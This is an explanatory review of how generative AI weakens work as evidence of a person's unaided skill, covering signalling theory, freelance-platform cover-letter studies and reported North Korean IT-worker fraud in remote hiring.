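# What Performance Reveals About a Person's Skill When AI Does the Work

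## How observers infer skill from work, and when AI breaks the inference

Employers, teachers and security analysts often need to know what a person can do, but they can rarely watch that person long enough to find out. Instead, they infer skill from work, such as an application letter, an exam paper or the code left behind after a break-in. This is reasonable as long as people who lack the skill cannot submit such work without finding someone to do it for them. Generative AI, software that produces text, code or images on request, weakens that condition. Good work may now come from a person who could not have produced it alone, and whoever judges it usually sees only the finished piece.

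A proxy is something observable that people use to estimate something they cannot observe. Suppose a publisher who needs a translator from Portuguese asks each candidate for a two-page sample. The publisher wants to know how well the candidate will handle four hundred pages over the coming year. Nobody can see that in advance, but the publisher can read two pages in ten minutes. For a long time, almost nobody could produce a fluent, accurate sample without knowing both languages well. Now a candidate can paste the original into a chatbot and send back a fluent sample within a minute.

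Even after hiring someone, an employer may not know for some time how skilled they are. In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) pointed out that a job may take time to learn, require training, or come with a contract that fixes the terms for a period. He compared hiring to buying a lottery ticket. An employer who could cheaply test skill directly would not need proxies for it.

### Four things an observer may want to know

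How much the publisher has lost depends on what the publisher wanted to learn.

An observer may want to know a candidate's unaided skill, which is what the person can do without AI. This matters if the contract forbids AI or the job is to catch a machine's mistakes. The observer may instead want to know the candidate's assisted performance, which is what the person produces with AI. If a translator will use a chatbot every working day, a sample made with the chatbot is a sensible test. A third possibility is the quality of the output itself, since someone who buys the finished book wants a good translation and need not care who or what made it. A fourth, which matters to security analysts but hardly to publishers, is the danger a person poses, meaning their ability together with their intent.

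A proxy can fail for one purpose and still work for another. A beginner may use AI to produce working malicious code that they could not have written alone. An analyst who infers expertise from the code will overestimate the beginner's unaided skill, but may be right about the harm the beginner could soon do with the same AI. The code may show little about whom the beginner wants to harm, or why. Spence noted in a footnote that the cost of a signal can correlate with one kind of capability and not another, so the same diploma may be informative for some jobs and useless for others.

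Unaided skill and performance with AI are measurably different. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, Riedl and Weidmann had 667 people solve reasoning tasks with and without AI, and estimated each person's ability to work alone and with AI separately. Skill at inferring what others know and think predicted success with AI but not success alone. The two abilities still overlap, since people who were strong alone also did best with AI, though weaker people gained the most from it.

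### Spence's signalling model

Spence argued that an employer can infer ability from something an applicant chooses to do, such as getting a degree, only if doing it is easier for able people than for others. An action that meets this condition is called a costly signal. Stafford, in *When trusted signals collapse*, states the condition in terms of fakers, who must find the signal harder to produce than honest people do.

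Spence's example has two groups of workers. Members of the first are worth 1 to the employer and members of the second are worth 2. An amount y of education costs the first group y and the second group y/2. The employer pays 2 to anyone whose education reaches some threshold and 1 to everyone else. The less productive workers skip the education if 2 minus the threshold is below 1, so the threshold has to be above 1. The more productive workers get it if 2 minus half the threshold is above 1, so the threshold has to be below 2. Any threshold between 1 and 2 therefore sorts the workers perfectly, and the employer's experience with the people hired confirms the rule. Education teaches nobody anything useful in this example and separates the workers only because it costs the less productive group more.

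The same logic applies to an application letter. Suppose the time and effort of writing a good letter amount to 1 for an able worker and 3 for a less able worker, and the job is worth 2 to either of them. The able worker gains 2 − 1 = 1 and writes the letter. The less able worker would end up with 2 − 3 = −1 and does not write one. If half of all applicants are able, an employer who receives a good letter can raise the probability that its writer is able from 50% to 100%.

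Now AI cuts both costs to 0.1. Each worker gains 1.9 by writing, so both write, and an employer who receives a good letter again has even odds that its writer is skilled. The employer may well keep requiring letters. Spence showed that a requirement can persist even when everyone meets it and it carries no information, because each applicant expects to be judged weak for not meeting it.

AI does lasting damage more by making the effort equal for both workers than by making it low. If AI had cut the effort to 0.1 and 0.3, both workers would write today's letter, but the employer could restore the old levels of 1 and 3 by asking for something ten times as demanding. When the effort is equal, no standard, however high, separates the two workers.

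*AI and the Market for Signals* (Cetemen and Ozdenoren, 2026) models intermediate cases, in which workers can buy AI output and submit it as their own. There is always an outcome in which the market still identifies everyone's ability, because able workers respond to the purchases of weaker ones by producing more. Unless AI is very cheap, the most able workers work harder than they did before AI. As its price approaches zero, however, standing out stops being worthwhile for anyone. If workers can also sell their output on the side while AI is abundant, what they submit no longer depends on how hard they work.

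Vaccari (2026), in *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling*, is more pessimistic about moderate improvements. Less able applicants save more effort by using AI, so they adopt it first. Over a range of quality, they can then produce a better letter with less effort than an able applicant who writes by hand. Able applicants could still stand out with a far better letter, but when that takes more effort than recognition is worth, both groups may send the same letter. Vaccari proposes using evidence that AI cannot easily supply, such as supervised work trials, though employers can run only a limited number of them.

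Even before AI, real signals were noisier than those in Spence's model. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied the freelance marketplace Freelancer.com and estimated a correlation of 0.55 between the tailoring of workers' written proposals and their ability before AI writing tools spread. A correlation of 1 would mean that one quantity determines the other exactly, and 0 would mean that the two have no linear relationship. A model that includes noise helps show how AI changes such correlations.

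### A measurement model of the weakened link

Educational testing has long treated a score as true ability plus noise, where noise covers luck with the questions, a bad night's sleep and the like. Topaz and Bahl (2026), in *What exam scores can and cannot prove about unauthorized AI assistance*, start from this equation. Hausman, Rigbi and Weisburd (2026), in *Generative AI's Impact on Student Achievement and Implications for Worker Productivity*, add the other ingredient when they note that, with AI available, a grade reflects the student's own knowledge and skills plus AI. A simple way to combine the two is:

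Performance = (1 − w) × skill + w × AI + noise

Here, skill means a person's skill without AI, and w is the weight of AI in the finished work, from 0 (none) to 1 (all of it). We assume that everyone has the same AI and gives it the same weight, that skill has a standard deviation of 1 across people, and that noise is unrelated to skill and has a standard deviation of 0.75.

The AI term is the same for everybody. It lifts all performances equally and adds nothing to the differences between people. What remains is (1 − w) × skill, with variance (1 − w)², and noise, with variance 0.75² = 0.5625. The covariance of performance with skill is 1 − w. Dividing by the two standard deviations gives:

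Correlation = (1 − w) / √((1 − w)² + 0.5625)

At w = 0 the correlation is 1/√1.5625 = 1/1.25 = 0.80. At w = 0.8 it is 0.2/√(0.04 + 0.5625) = 0.2/0.776 = 0.26. Decoupling is this weakening of the statistical link between observed work and a person's unaided skill. The last column below uses the correlation to show how often an observer who picks the better of two pieces also picks the more skilled person, if skill and noise follow bell curves.

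| Weight of AI (w) | Standard deviation of performance | Correlation with skill | Better piece comes from the more skilled person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.25 | 0.80 | 80% |
| 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.55 | 69% |
| 0.8 | 0.78 | 0.26 | 58% |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0 | 50% |

The formula does not include the quality of the AI. A better model improves everyone's work, but it weakens the link between skill and performance only if people also let it do more. The result also depends heavily on the noise staying constant. If AI shrank the noise in the same proportion as the contribution of skill, the correlation would stay at 0.80 for any w below 1, though observers would have to look more closely to see the smaller differences. Some noise probably does shrink, since chatbots make few spelling mistakes, but there is no obvious reason for AI to reduce disagreement among graders or luck with the topic.

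Researchers can't observe skill directly outside the model, so they compare two pieces of work by the same person. With the numbers above, two unaided pieces would correlate at 0.80 × 0.80 = 0.64. An unaided exam and homework done at w = 0.8 would correlate at 0.80 × 0.26 = 0.21. Wang, Xia and Ye (2025), in *Synthetic Fluency and Epistemic Offloading in Undergraduate Mathematics*, found values mostly in between. Homework correlated with the supervised final exam at 0.41 and 0.55 in two business calculus classes, and at 0.27 and 0.39 in two classes of a harder calculus course. They had no pre-AI classes for comparison, and average homework scores were close to the maximum, which tends to lower a correlation on its own.

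### What restores the link, and what reverses it

The example assumes that everyone gets the same help from AI, but in practice some people use it better than others. Whether the work is still a good proxy for skill depends on whether those people are also the more skilled ones. Suppose each extra unit of skill also makes a person's AI output half a unit better. At w = 0.8 the total contribution of skill is then 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6, and the correlation between work and skill rises from 0.26 to 0.62. If talent for using AI is instead unrelated to unaided skill and varies just as much, the correlation with unaided skill falls from 0.26 to 0.18. The correlation with talent for using AI is 0.72, so the work is a decent proxy for how well the person performs with AI.

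A randomised trial in Argentina suggests that the first case is true to a small extent. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026) asked 1,174 adults to diagnose a business problem and reply to an email from their boss, with or without an AI assistant. More-educated participants outscored less-educated ones by 0.548 standard deviations without the assistant and by 0.139 with it, because the less educated had the larger uplift (the difference between what people achieve with AI and what similar people achieve without it). In the chat logs, better-educated participants used the assistant somewhat more effectively, which helps explain why a gap remained. When participants who had used the assistant then worked without it, the gap between the more and less educated was 0.200.

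The link between skill and output also returns where AI fails on the hard parts of a job. *Automation Experiments and Inequality* (Benzell and Myers, 2025) models a job with two tasks, in which people delegate a task only when AI does it better than they would. In the simplest case, output is the square root of the product of the two task levels. For example, an able worker with a level of 4 on both tasks produces 4, and a less able worker with a level of 1 on both produces 1, a gap of 3. If AI reaches level 4 on the first task, only the less able worker gains, producing 2, and the gap narrows to 2. If AI reaches level 16 on that task but still cannot do the second, both workers delegate the first task, they produce 8 and 4, and the gap widens to 4.

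This holds when people who are good at one task tend to be good at the other. When people who are good at one tend to be worse at the other, the gap can widen first. AI does not always narrow the gap between stronger and weaker workers. Of the ten studies of AI at work that Benzell and Myers list, seven found the gap narrowing and three found it widening (in investment analysis, entrepreneurship and debating).

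An observer can also change the test conditions. Banning AI during an evaluation brings w back towards 0, and *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) treats such a ban as a way to restore a signal's value. It also cites a subtler method from Jabarian and Reshidi, who let applicants choose between an AI and a human evaluator. Stronger and weaker applicants chose differently, so the choice itself was informative.

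The link between skill and performance can turn negative if the least skilled people rely on AI most. For example, one person might have skill 1 and another skill −1, with AI worth 1.5 on the same scale. The skilled person gives AI a weight of 0.2 and performs at 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 1.5 = 1.1. The unskilled person gives it a weight of 0.9 and performs better, at 0.1 × (−1) + 0.9 × 1.5 = 1.25. This reversal requires AI to be better than the skilled person. If AI were worth only 0.8, the two would score 0.96 and 0.62, and the skilled person would perform better.

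There is evidence that students rely on AI unevenly. *Argus* (2026), which scores students' homework for signs of AI use, reports correlations of about −0.52 between those scores and each of two midterm exams in spring 2026. In spring 2020, the same score had a weak positive correlation with exam results. Weak students may turn to AI more, or AI may keep students from learning, and the 2026 correlation cannot distinguish between these explanations. The second is plausible. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), a study with logic puzzles, participants who spent more of a session working without the available AI improved more from the pre-session test to the post-session test.

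There is little evidence for a full reversal, where better work indicates a less skilled person. Wang and colleagues found a correlation of −0.18 between homework and final exam scores in one linear algebra class, and interpreted it as a sign of dependence on AI. But their linear algebra classes typically had 25 to 30 students, and chance can easily produce a correlation of that size in such a small class.

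### How this differs from cheating and ghostwriting

People have always been able to submit someone else's work. In the letter example, a less able worker could pay a ghostwriter 2.5 instead of writing the letter at a cost of 3. But the job is worth only 2, so the worker would still lose by applying, and the letter still signals ability. When AI writes the letter for 0.1, the less able worker gains by applying too, and the letter no longer separates the two. AI is also faster. A ghostwriter needs hours or days for each letter, whereas AI writes polished text, in Galdin and Silbert's words, "in seconds at virtually no cost", so an applicant can tailor a hundred letters in an evening.

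Availability probably matters most, because performance is still a useful proxy for skill when only a few people cheat. Suppose in the measurement model that one person in ten, regardless of skill, submits bought work 1.5 standard deviations above the average, while everyone else works alone. The correlation between performance and skill falls from 0.80 to 0.70. If nine in ten do so, it falls to 0.11. A human ghostwriter has to be found, paid and trusted to keep quiet, and can serve only so many clients. A chatbot has no such limits, and using one often breaks no rule, so observers cannot rely on fear of punishment to keep its use rare. Where rules do exist, many people ignore them. Cetemen and Ozdenoren cite a survey of 95,513 students at twenty US universities, in which about one in ten AI users, and 26% of daily users, were estimated to have submitted AI-generated content knowing it might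 not be allowed.

Before modern chatbots, unsupervised exam scores could still indicate skill despite ordinary cheating. Requests to Chegg, a "homework help" website, rose 196% in five subjects between April–August 2019 and the same months of 2020, when the pandemic had moved exams online. Yet in 18 pandemic-era courses with roughly 2,000 students, unsupervised exam scores still correlated at 0.59 with the same students' supervised results. Topaz and Bahl, who collect these figures, also cite a pooled estimate of 0.58 from earlier studies of ability tests. They compare both with a single class at Brown University in spring 2026, where a take-home midterm and a supervised final correlated at 0.06. Widespread use of AI on the midterm would explain the low correlation, but so would a final that tested substantially different material, and the scores are not enough to tell which happened.

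## Cover letters on Freelancer.com

Freelancer.com is one of the largest online marketplaces for short remote jobs. An employer posts a task, such as building a web shop, and freelancers reply with a price (their bid) and a short letter. The employer also sees each applicant's country, ratings and past reviews, but has almost never worked with any of them. Employers have little time to study anyone closely. In the Tuck School of Business' *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?*, the economist Anaïs Galdin says they typically receive around 60 applications within a few minutes.

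Galdin and Silbert obtained Freelancer.com's internal records on about 61,000 coding jobs with budgets of $30 to $250, posted between January 2021 and July 2024. The jobs drew 2.7 million applications from 212,000 workers. ChatGPT was released in November 2022, about midway through this period. In April 2023 the platform added its own AI tool, which writes a cover letter from the job post and the worker's profile in one click. Employers could not see who had used it. The average job drew 29 applications before ChatGPT and 63 afterwards.

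### Measuring tailoring and effort

Nobody can read millions of letters, so Galdin and Silbert had a language model (Meta's Llama 4 Maverick) grade each one against its job post. The model answered nine questions with 0, 1 or 2 points each. Five concern the specific job, for example whether the applicant has read the details, understands the goal and offers a plan. The other four concern things that a reusable letter can also have, such as clear English and evidence of relevant experience. Job-specific points count double, and the total is rescaled to run from 0 to 18:

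Score = 18/28 × (2 × job-specific points + general points)

A letter with all 8 general points and no job-specific ones scores 18/28 × 8 = 5.1, about the average before ChatGPT. Adding half of the 10 job-specific points, which count double, raises the score to 18/28 × (10 + 8) = 11.6. Galdin and Silbert gave no job-specific points to a letter that differed by less than 4% from another by the same worker. On a small sample, the model's ratings differed from a human reader's no more than two readers' ratings differed from each other.

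The study measures effort as the time between a worker's first click on the job post and the submission of the letter, which is available for about 70% of applications. Before ChatGPT, this time averaged a minute and a half. That is very little time for a signal that is supposed to take effort, but it adds up for someone who applies for dozens of jobs.

Two pairs of letters illustrate how the relationship between time spent and score changed. Before ChatGPT, an employer wanted a shop page where customers could design their own blankets. One applicant spent 33 seconds on a mostly generic letter that scored 6.0, and another spent 2.2 minutes, discussed the options customers would need and scored 14.8. After ChatGPT, an employer wanted a website for a car finance company. An applicant who used the platform's tool spent 31 seconds and scored 14.8, and one who wrote without it spent 2.3 minutes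 and scored 10.9.

### What a good letter was worth

Before ChatGPT, a cover letter score one standard deviation higher improved a worker's chance of being hired as much as lowering the bid by $26. Employers cared mostly about the job-specific part of the score. Galdin and Silbert estimated that one standard deviation was worth about $27 for the job-specific points and $7 for the general ones, such as polished English.

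Among the people employers hired, those with higher-scoring letters more often finished the job with a five-star rating, and effort accounted for a large part of this link. Individual workers also scored higher on the letters they spent longer writing, so good writers being slow and careful doesn't fully explain the pattern.

| | Before ChatGPT | March–July 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Average tailoring score (0–18) | 5.2 | 7.5 |
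| Standard deviation of the score | 3.0 | 4.6 |
| Value to employers of a score one standard deviation higher | $26 | $15 |
| Change in the chance of a five-star completion per extra point | +1.7 percentage points | none detectable |

Employers began responding less to tailored letters soon after the release of ChatGPT, and less still once the platform introduced its own tool. This timing makes AI the most plausible cause. Despite the large fall to $15, employers still paid something for tailored letters, even though the score no longer predicted how the job would turn out. They may have been slow to adjust, or they may still have learned something from the letters that star ratings don't capture.

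Cover letter scores varied more than before because some workers used AI and others did not. Among letters written with the platform's tool, those that took longer scored lower on average. Effort still predicted five-star completions almost as well as before ChatGPT, but employers could no longer judge it from the letter.

### Inferring ability from effort

These comparisons cannot show how good the hired workers were, or separate the effect of losing the signal from AI's other effects on the market. To do both, Galdin and Silbert built a model of hiring as it worked before ChatGPT. In the model, workers send costly signals, as in Spence's theory, and also compete on price.

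Each worker in the model has an ability and a cost, which is the lowest payment they would accept for the job. The worker chooses a bid and how much effort to put into the cover letter. The letter's score rises with effort but also depends partly on luck, and effort is easier for abler workers. The employer estimates each applicant's ability from the score, the bid and the worker's visible traits, then hires whoever seems the best value, or nobody.

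Researchers observe bids, effort and hiring decisions, but not workers' costs or abilities. They can recover both by assuming that workers choose sensibly. Suppose a worker bids $120 and has a 4% chance of getting the job, and each extra dollar would cut that chance by 0.05 percentage points. Bidding a dollar more would gain the worker 4 cents on average and lose 0.05% of the profit from the job. At the best bid, the gain equals the loss, so the profit must be $0.04/0.0005 = $80, and the worker's cost is $120 − $80 = $40.

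The same reasoning applies to effort. If another minute on the letter would raise the chance of being hired by 0.5 percentage points, it is worth 0.005 × $80 = 40 cents. If a worker stops after two minutes, the next minute must cost them about 40 cents. A second worker who faces the same odds but stops after half a minute reaches that cost sooner. In the model, e minutes of effort cost e²/(2A) dollars, where A rises with ability, so after e minutes further effort costs e/A dollars per minute. The first worker's A is therefore 2/0.4 = 5, and the second's is 0.5/0.4 = 1.25.

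"Ability" here means whatever lets a worker apply well with little effort, which may be coding skill, familiarity with that kind of task or interest in the job. Galdin and Silbert did not test anyone's programming. The correlation of 0.55 between score and ability also partly results from their method, since they infer ability from effort and effort produces the score. The estimates do have some outside support, because among the people hired, higher estimated ability predicted five-star completions even when they held the letter's score, the bid and the worker's reputation constant.

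The estimates imply that employers valued a worker at the 80th percentile of this ability $97 more than one at the 20th, in a market where the average winning bid was about $113. Country, reputation and speed of response together explained only about 3% of the variation in the kind of ability that letters revealed. Reviews also appealed to employers directly, and the model includes this effect separately. At equal estimated ability and equal bids, employers valued a worker with a high reputation about $87 more than a newcomer.

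Oddly, more than a quarter of workers have a negative estimated cost, as if they would pay to be hired. Galdin and Silbert attribute this to the model covering one job at a time, which leaves out the value of a first good review.

### A simulated market without letters

Galdin and Silbert then simulated the market with letters that carry no information. Employers know only the bids and the visible traits, and workers adjust their bids. Employers hire workers from the top fifth of ability 19% less often, and workers from the bottom fifth 14% more often, than in the simulated market where letters are informative. Average wages fall by 5%, and total surplus (the combined gains of workers and employers) falls by 1%.

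The changes in hiring are much larger than the change in surplus. Employers get less able workers but pay them less, and end up slightly better off. Workers lose about 4% of their gains, though the time they save by not writing letters makes up for part of the loss. Price matters more once letters are gone, and more able workers find it harder to compete by bidding low because they tend to have somewhat higher costs. Workers in the top fifth for both ability and cost lose the most, with 24% fewer hires. The biggest winners are the least able workers with the highest costs, whose chances of being hired rise by 39%, though from a low level.

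All four headline figures describe a hypothetical market. Galdin and Silbert estimated the model on data from before ChatGPT and assumed that letters had become useless, but employers in 2024 still valued them more than half as much as before. The actual loss from weaker letters was probably smaller. The simulation also leaves out any help that AI gives with the job itself. If a weak programmer with a chatbot now delivers what a strong one used to, the employer loses less by hiring the weak one than the model implies. The share of jobs completed on the platform hardly changed after ChatGPT. That could reflect either a small loss from worse hiring or a larger loss offset by better tools.

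### The platform's own writing tool

Only members on the Plus plan or higher could use the platform's AI tool, so its launch gave other researchers a way to measure how AI affected individual workers. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2026) compares how the letters of workers with access changed after the launch with how the letters of workers without access changed. This design, called difference-in-differences, removes the effect of anything that influenced both groups equally. The data cover 5.8 million applications for web programming and internet marketing jobs between January and September 2023, but the comparison uses only 18,248 workers who were active both before and after the launch and whose access did not change.

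The researchers' main difficulty was that OpenAI had released GPT-4 five weeks before the tool came out. They had to assume that any effect GPT-4 had on the gap between the two groups had levelled off within a month.

Cui and colleagues measured tailoring more simply than Galdin and Silbert, by the overlap in distinctive words between the letter and the job post. Access to the tool raised tailoring by 0.16 standard deviations. Many workers with access rarely used it, and the estimated effect of using it was 1.31 standard deviations. Weaker writers gained more from access, and a worker whose earlier letters were one standard deviation better tailored than average gained about half as much as the average worker.

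The effect on callbacks, meaning private messages from an employer to an applicant, is less certain. Access raised the chance of a callback by 0.38 percentage points from a base of 7.4%. But the estimate is not robust to modest departures from the assumption that the two groups would otherwise have followed the same trend, and Cui and colleagues call it only suggestive.

The evidence on employers is firmer. After the launch, the link between tailoring and callbacks weakened by 52%, and the link with job offers disappeared. Employers who had hired on the platform before adjusted more than those who had not (51% against 29%). Tailoring explained little of who got a callback even before the launch, and most of that small contribution disappeared afterward.

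The link between tailoring and callbacks fell by 70% for letters written with the AI tool and by 36% for letters written without it. Workers who still wrote careful letters themselves seem to have been hurt by other people's use of AI, as one would expect if employers cannot tell the two kinds of letter apart. Some of the letters written without the tool probably came from ChatGPT, so the 36% probably overstates the drop for letters people wrote entirely themselves.

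Workers submitted most AI drafts with little or no editing. Spending one standard deviation more time editing a draft than was usual for them was associated with a 0.29 percentage point higher chance of an offer, about two thirds of the average offer rate for AI-assisted letters. Workers may edit more when a job suits them, so the editing itself may not have caused the increase. Workers who had been good writers earlier also edited more, which suggests that AI had not erased every difference between applicants.

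### Why better letters might not bring more interviews

*Labor market signals* (Nejad, Musillo and colleagues, 2026) reports two field experiments on cover letters. Language models improved the letters, especially those of weaker applicants, but the improved letters did not bring more interview invitations. When recruiters learned that applicants were using language models, they placed more value on high-quality letters written by people.

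The two studies may not disagree, because an effect close to zero is consistent with both results. The experiments tested the use of AI, so they should be compared with Cui and colleagues' estimate for using the tool, not their estimate for having access to it. The estimate for use is a gain of 3.2 percentage points in callbacks, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.1 to 6.3.

If the difference is real, the most likely reason is that the tools improved different parts of the letter. Nejad and colleagues report that the gains were concentrated in standardised sections that carry little weight with recruiters. The Freelancer tool tailored letters to the job post, and employers on that platform had been paying for that tailoring. Galdin and Silbert's estimates of $27 for job-specific points and $7 for general ones fit this explanation. A tool that improves only the general points would probably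 change few decisions.

The outcomes also differ. A callback on Freelancer.com is a chat message that takes the employer almost no effort, while an interview takes up someone's time. Employers may be willing to message a few more people because of a good letter, but not to interview them. Cui and colleagues' results offer some support for this, since tailored letters were still somewhat associated with callbacks after the launch but not with offers.

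### From letters to reviews and price

Employers on Freelancer.com who trusted letters less turned mainly to reviews. Cui and colleagues found that the link between callbacks and a worker's reputation score, which summarises past work and ratings, grew 22% stronger after the launch. The link between reputation and final offers did not change detectably. In Galdin and Silbert's data, a reputation score one standard deviation higher was worth the same as a $28 lower bid before ChatGPT and a $46 lower bid in 2024. Part of that increase may have come from the doubling of applications per job rather than from distrust of letters, since sorting by reputation is a quick way to shorten a list.

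There is much less evidence that employers began to rely more on price. Bids affected hiring about as strongly in 2024 as before ChatGPT, and Cui and colleagues found no significant change in how employers responded to them. They also found no change in wages, hiring or job completion in the tool's first five months. The simulated 5% fall in wages assumes a complete loss of information, which had not happened by then.

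Siddiq and Zhang (2026), in *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization*, studied a rival platform, Upwork, over a longer period, following 49,610 workers from January 2021 to March 2026. They trained a model to predict how many contracts each worker would win, using the worker's posted hourly rate and three kinds of information about skill: self-descriptions, education and work history, and reputation on the platform. They then measured how much each item contributed to the predictions, and compared job categories more and less exposed to AI before and after ChatGPT's release.

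In the most exposed categories, the combined importance of the skill information fell by about 7.8% relative to categories with no exposure, and the importance of price rose by about 1.1%. Both effects grew over time. Demand also moved towards cheaper workers, and workers with strong profiles lost part of their advantage.

Siddiq and Zhang's explanation differs from Galdin and Silbert's. Employers on Freelancer.com may still want able workers but have trouble finding them. Siddiq and Zhang suggest that clients on Upwork may care less about the difference, because AI makes the output of different workers more alike. If clients had only stopped believing what workers write about themselves, one would expect them to rely more on degrees and reviews, which are harder to fake. The combined figure that fell includes both, but reviews could have gained importance while self-descriptions lost more.

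Another weakness of the data is that Siddiq and Zhang saw most of each profile, including the hourly rate, only as it stood in March 2026, so they had to assume it had not changed much since 2021. They reconstructed reputation for each quarter, but workers who had closed their accounts are missing. They also could not see cover letters, so the study cannot show whether clients on Upwork lost trust in them.

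### Do good workers who write badly gain?

One reply is that the old test was unfair. Some excellent programmers write poor letters, especially in a second language, and about half the workers in Galdin and Silbert's earlier sample lived in India or Pakistan. If AI writes everyone's letter, these programmers no longer lose jobs for a reason unrelated to the work.

The reply is strongest for spelling and grammar. Cui and colleagues cite an earlier study by Wiles, Munyikwa and a co-author, in which writing software without generative AI made job seekers more likely to be hired, and employers were no less satisfied with the people they hired. Mistakes in English had apparently kept employers from recognizing good workers. This kind of help makes a letter easier to read without giving the false impression that the applicant has studied the job.

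Tailoring a cover letter showed that the applicant had read the post and thought about the task, and before ChatGPT it predicted whether they would do the job well. A worker with imperfect English could still tailor a letter. The applicant who scored 14.8 for the blanket shop wrote in broken sentences but had clearly understood what the employer wanted. So the test that AI weakened on Freelancer.com was mostly not a test of English.

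The simulated market also gives the reply little support. Without letters, employers hire newcomers 6.7% less often and workers from South Asia 2.5% less often, while they hire workers from English-speaking countries 4.5% more often and those with high reputations 2.2% more often. A good letter had been one of the few ways for a newcomer to compete with someone who had fifty reviews. Hiring did shift towards reputation after the AI tool launched, so the worry about newcomers is not just hypothetical. Their share of applications had meanwhile grown from 13% to 21%.

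But the simulation cannot show whether this reply is right, because Galdin and Silbert infer ability from how easily people produce good letters. A good programmer who finds letters a chore therefore counts as a less able worker, and some of the "low-ability" workers who gain in the simulation may be such programmers. To find out, researchers would have to test applicants' programming separately from their writing and then see whether, among weak writers, AI letters help good programmers more than bad ones, which none of these studies does.

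Galdin suggests that employers could also judge newcomers by live interviews, tests, or paid trials instead of letters or reviews. In a paid trial, the employer hires a freelancer for the first 10% of a job and decides about the rest afterwards. This lets a newcomer without reviews, or a programmer who writes badly, show work done with the same AI tools they would use for the rest of the job.

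## Technical interviews and fraudulent remote workers

Before hiring a full-time programmer, companies usually interview candidates, often over video, and have them write code, either live or at home. North Korea has still been getting workers through this process under false names for years. The workers take remote IT jobs at foreign companies and hand most of their pay to the government, which spends it on nuclear weapons and missiles. The US Treasury put the proceeds at nearly $800 million in 2024, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie's *Multiple Governments Issue Joint Alert on North Korean IT Workers*. Fortune's *North Korean IT worker infiltrations exploded* (2025) reported that the security company CrowdStrike counted more than 320 companies that had hired such workers within twelve months, up 220%.

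### What AI did for the workers

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes how some of these workers used Claude, the company's AI model. They first invented a person with a degree, a career and a portfolio of past projects. Claude then tailored the résumé and cover letter to each job, rehearsed interview questions with them and helped them in real time during coding tests. Once hired, they used Claude to write code, respond to colleagues' comments on it and draft everyday messages.

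Anthropic judged about 80% of the use to be consistent with someone already holding a job. Front-end development (building the parts of a website or app that users see) made up 61% of the use, general programming 26%, interview preparation 10% and back-end development 3%.

Based on what the workers asked Claude, Anthropic concluded that they apparently could not write code, fix routine bugs or send a professional email without help. Its sample questions, which it labels as simulated, include how to check whether the Go programming language is installed, how to use Outlook, and what a colleague meant by a cheerful message about a picnic.

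Someone who asks such things probably has large gaps in their knowledge of both programming and office life. But Anthropic never saw these people work without Claude, and competent programmers also ask AI for routine code. Another sample question, about running the data-streaming system Kafka on a Kubernetes cluster, could easily come from a good engineer who is new to those tools. Anthropic doesn't say how many accounts there were or how common the most basic questions were.

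Governments describe more capable workers. The *Alert to Countries, Companies, and Other Entities Regarding North Korean IT Workers* (2026), issued jointly by Japan's Ministry of Finance and other governments, says that North Korean IT workers "often possess high-level skills". Microsoft's *AI as tradecraft* (2026) reports that AI lets them meet expectations "even in unfamiliar domains". That would fit people who know one kind of programming and take jobs in another.

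Both pictures could be accurate. North Korea used to train its IT workers for years at elite universities, and Anthropic argues that AI has removed this bottleneck. Less-trained recruits may now work alongside the older experts, and the recruits would probably ask Claude the most basic questions. Nobody has published a test of what either group can do without AI.

### Why some of them kept their jobs

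Anthropic says the workers passed technical interviews and then delivered work that satisfied their employers. It cites public reporting that these employers included Fortune 500 companies. If the workers could not code, the interviews revealed neither who they were nor what they could do unaided.

This is less strange if the interview accidentally measured assisted performance. A candidate who uses Claude to pass a coding test and then to do the job has given the employer a fair sample of their work. If the employer wanted only working web pages, the candidate may have delivered them.

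However, the employer badly misjudged the danger. The FBI's *North Korean IT Workers Expanding Use of Facilitators, Broadening Recruitment* (2026) warns that these workers almost always take company data, since most have orders to record their screens, and that some extort their victims. A coding test would not reveal these risks, even if the candidate took it honestly.

A simpler explanation for the acceptable work is that someone else did it. The FBI says that North Koreans increasingly get a job and then pay freelancers, usually in Pakistan, India, Nigeria or neighbouring countries, a fraction of the salary to do it. *People, Process, Personas*, an investigation of one North Korean team by the security company Nisos, found three arrangements: the North Korean posed as the employee and did the work, an American posed as the employee while the North Korean did the work, or the North Korean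 posed as the employee while a paid third party did the work. In the third arrangement, the output is not evidence of the North Korean's skill, with or without AI.

Interviews did stop some of the team's attempts to get hired. Between December 2024 and September 2025, its 22 members sent at least 166,893 applications and took part in more than 21,645 interviews, and Nisos counted 76 job offers. About 13% of applications led to an interview, but only 0.35% of interviews led to an offer. (Nisos's own summary gives 0.35% as the share of applications that led to an offer, but that share is actually 0.05%.) Hiring usually takes several rounds, but even if each offer took five interviews, the successful attempts would account for 380 interviews, less than 2% of the total.

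Employers may have rejected the rest because they were suspicious, the answers were weak or someone else was better. Whatever the reason, the team could tolerate a very high failure rate. Each member averaged 984 interviews in about nine months, or roughly five per working day, and received an average of 3.5 offers. AI produced the résumés and many of the answers, so another attempt took little effort.

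### AI use in live interviews

A live interview used to be hard to fake because the candidate had to answer at once. Nisos' *Inside a DPRK Employment Fraud Operation* (DPRK refers to North Korea) describes a team whose members ran ChatGPT in a transparent window over the video call, so they could read its answers while appearing to look at the interviewer. In other interviews, an American sat in front of the camera while a North Korean supplied the technical answers remotely. Microsoft also observed workers using voice-changing software to hide their accents.

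There is much less evidence about ordinary applicants. *Four Years of GenAI* (Mahmoud, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 24 people who hire software engineers in ten countries. Policies on using AI in interviews were still emerging, and respondents were split on whether they preferred candidates who show skill with AI tools. Many had moved to live assessments or to open-ended tasks that are harder for AI. An earlier survey of 32 recruiters, *The Impact of Generative AI-Powered Code Generation Tools on Software Engineer Hiring* (2024), found that most had not adapted their evaluations at all.

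Both samples are tiny and consist of different people, so they are weak evidence of a trend. They also cannot show how many candidates secretly use AI, because interviewers can report only the cases they notice. A better study would give the same candidates similar questions over video and in a supervised room, then compare their scores.

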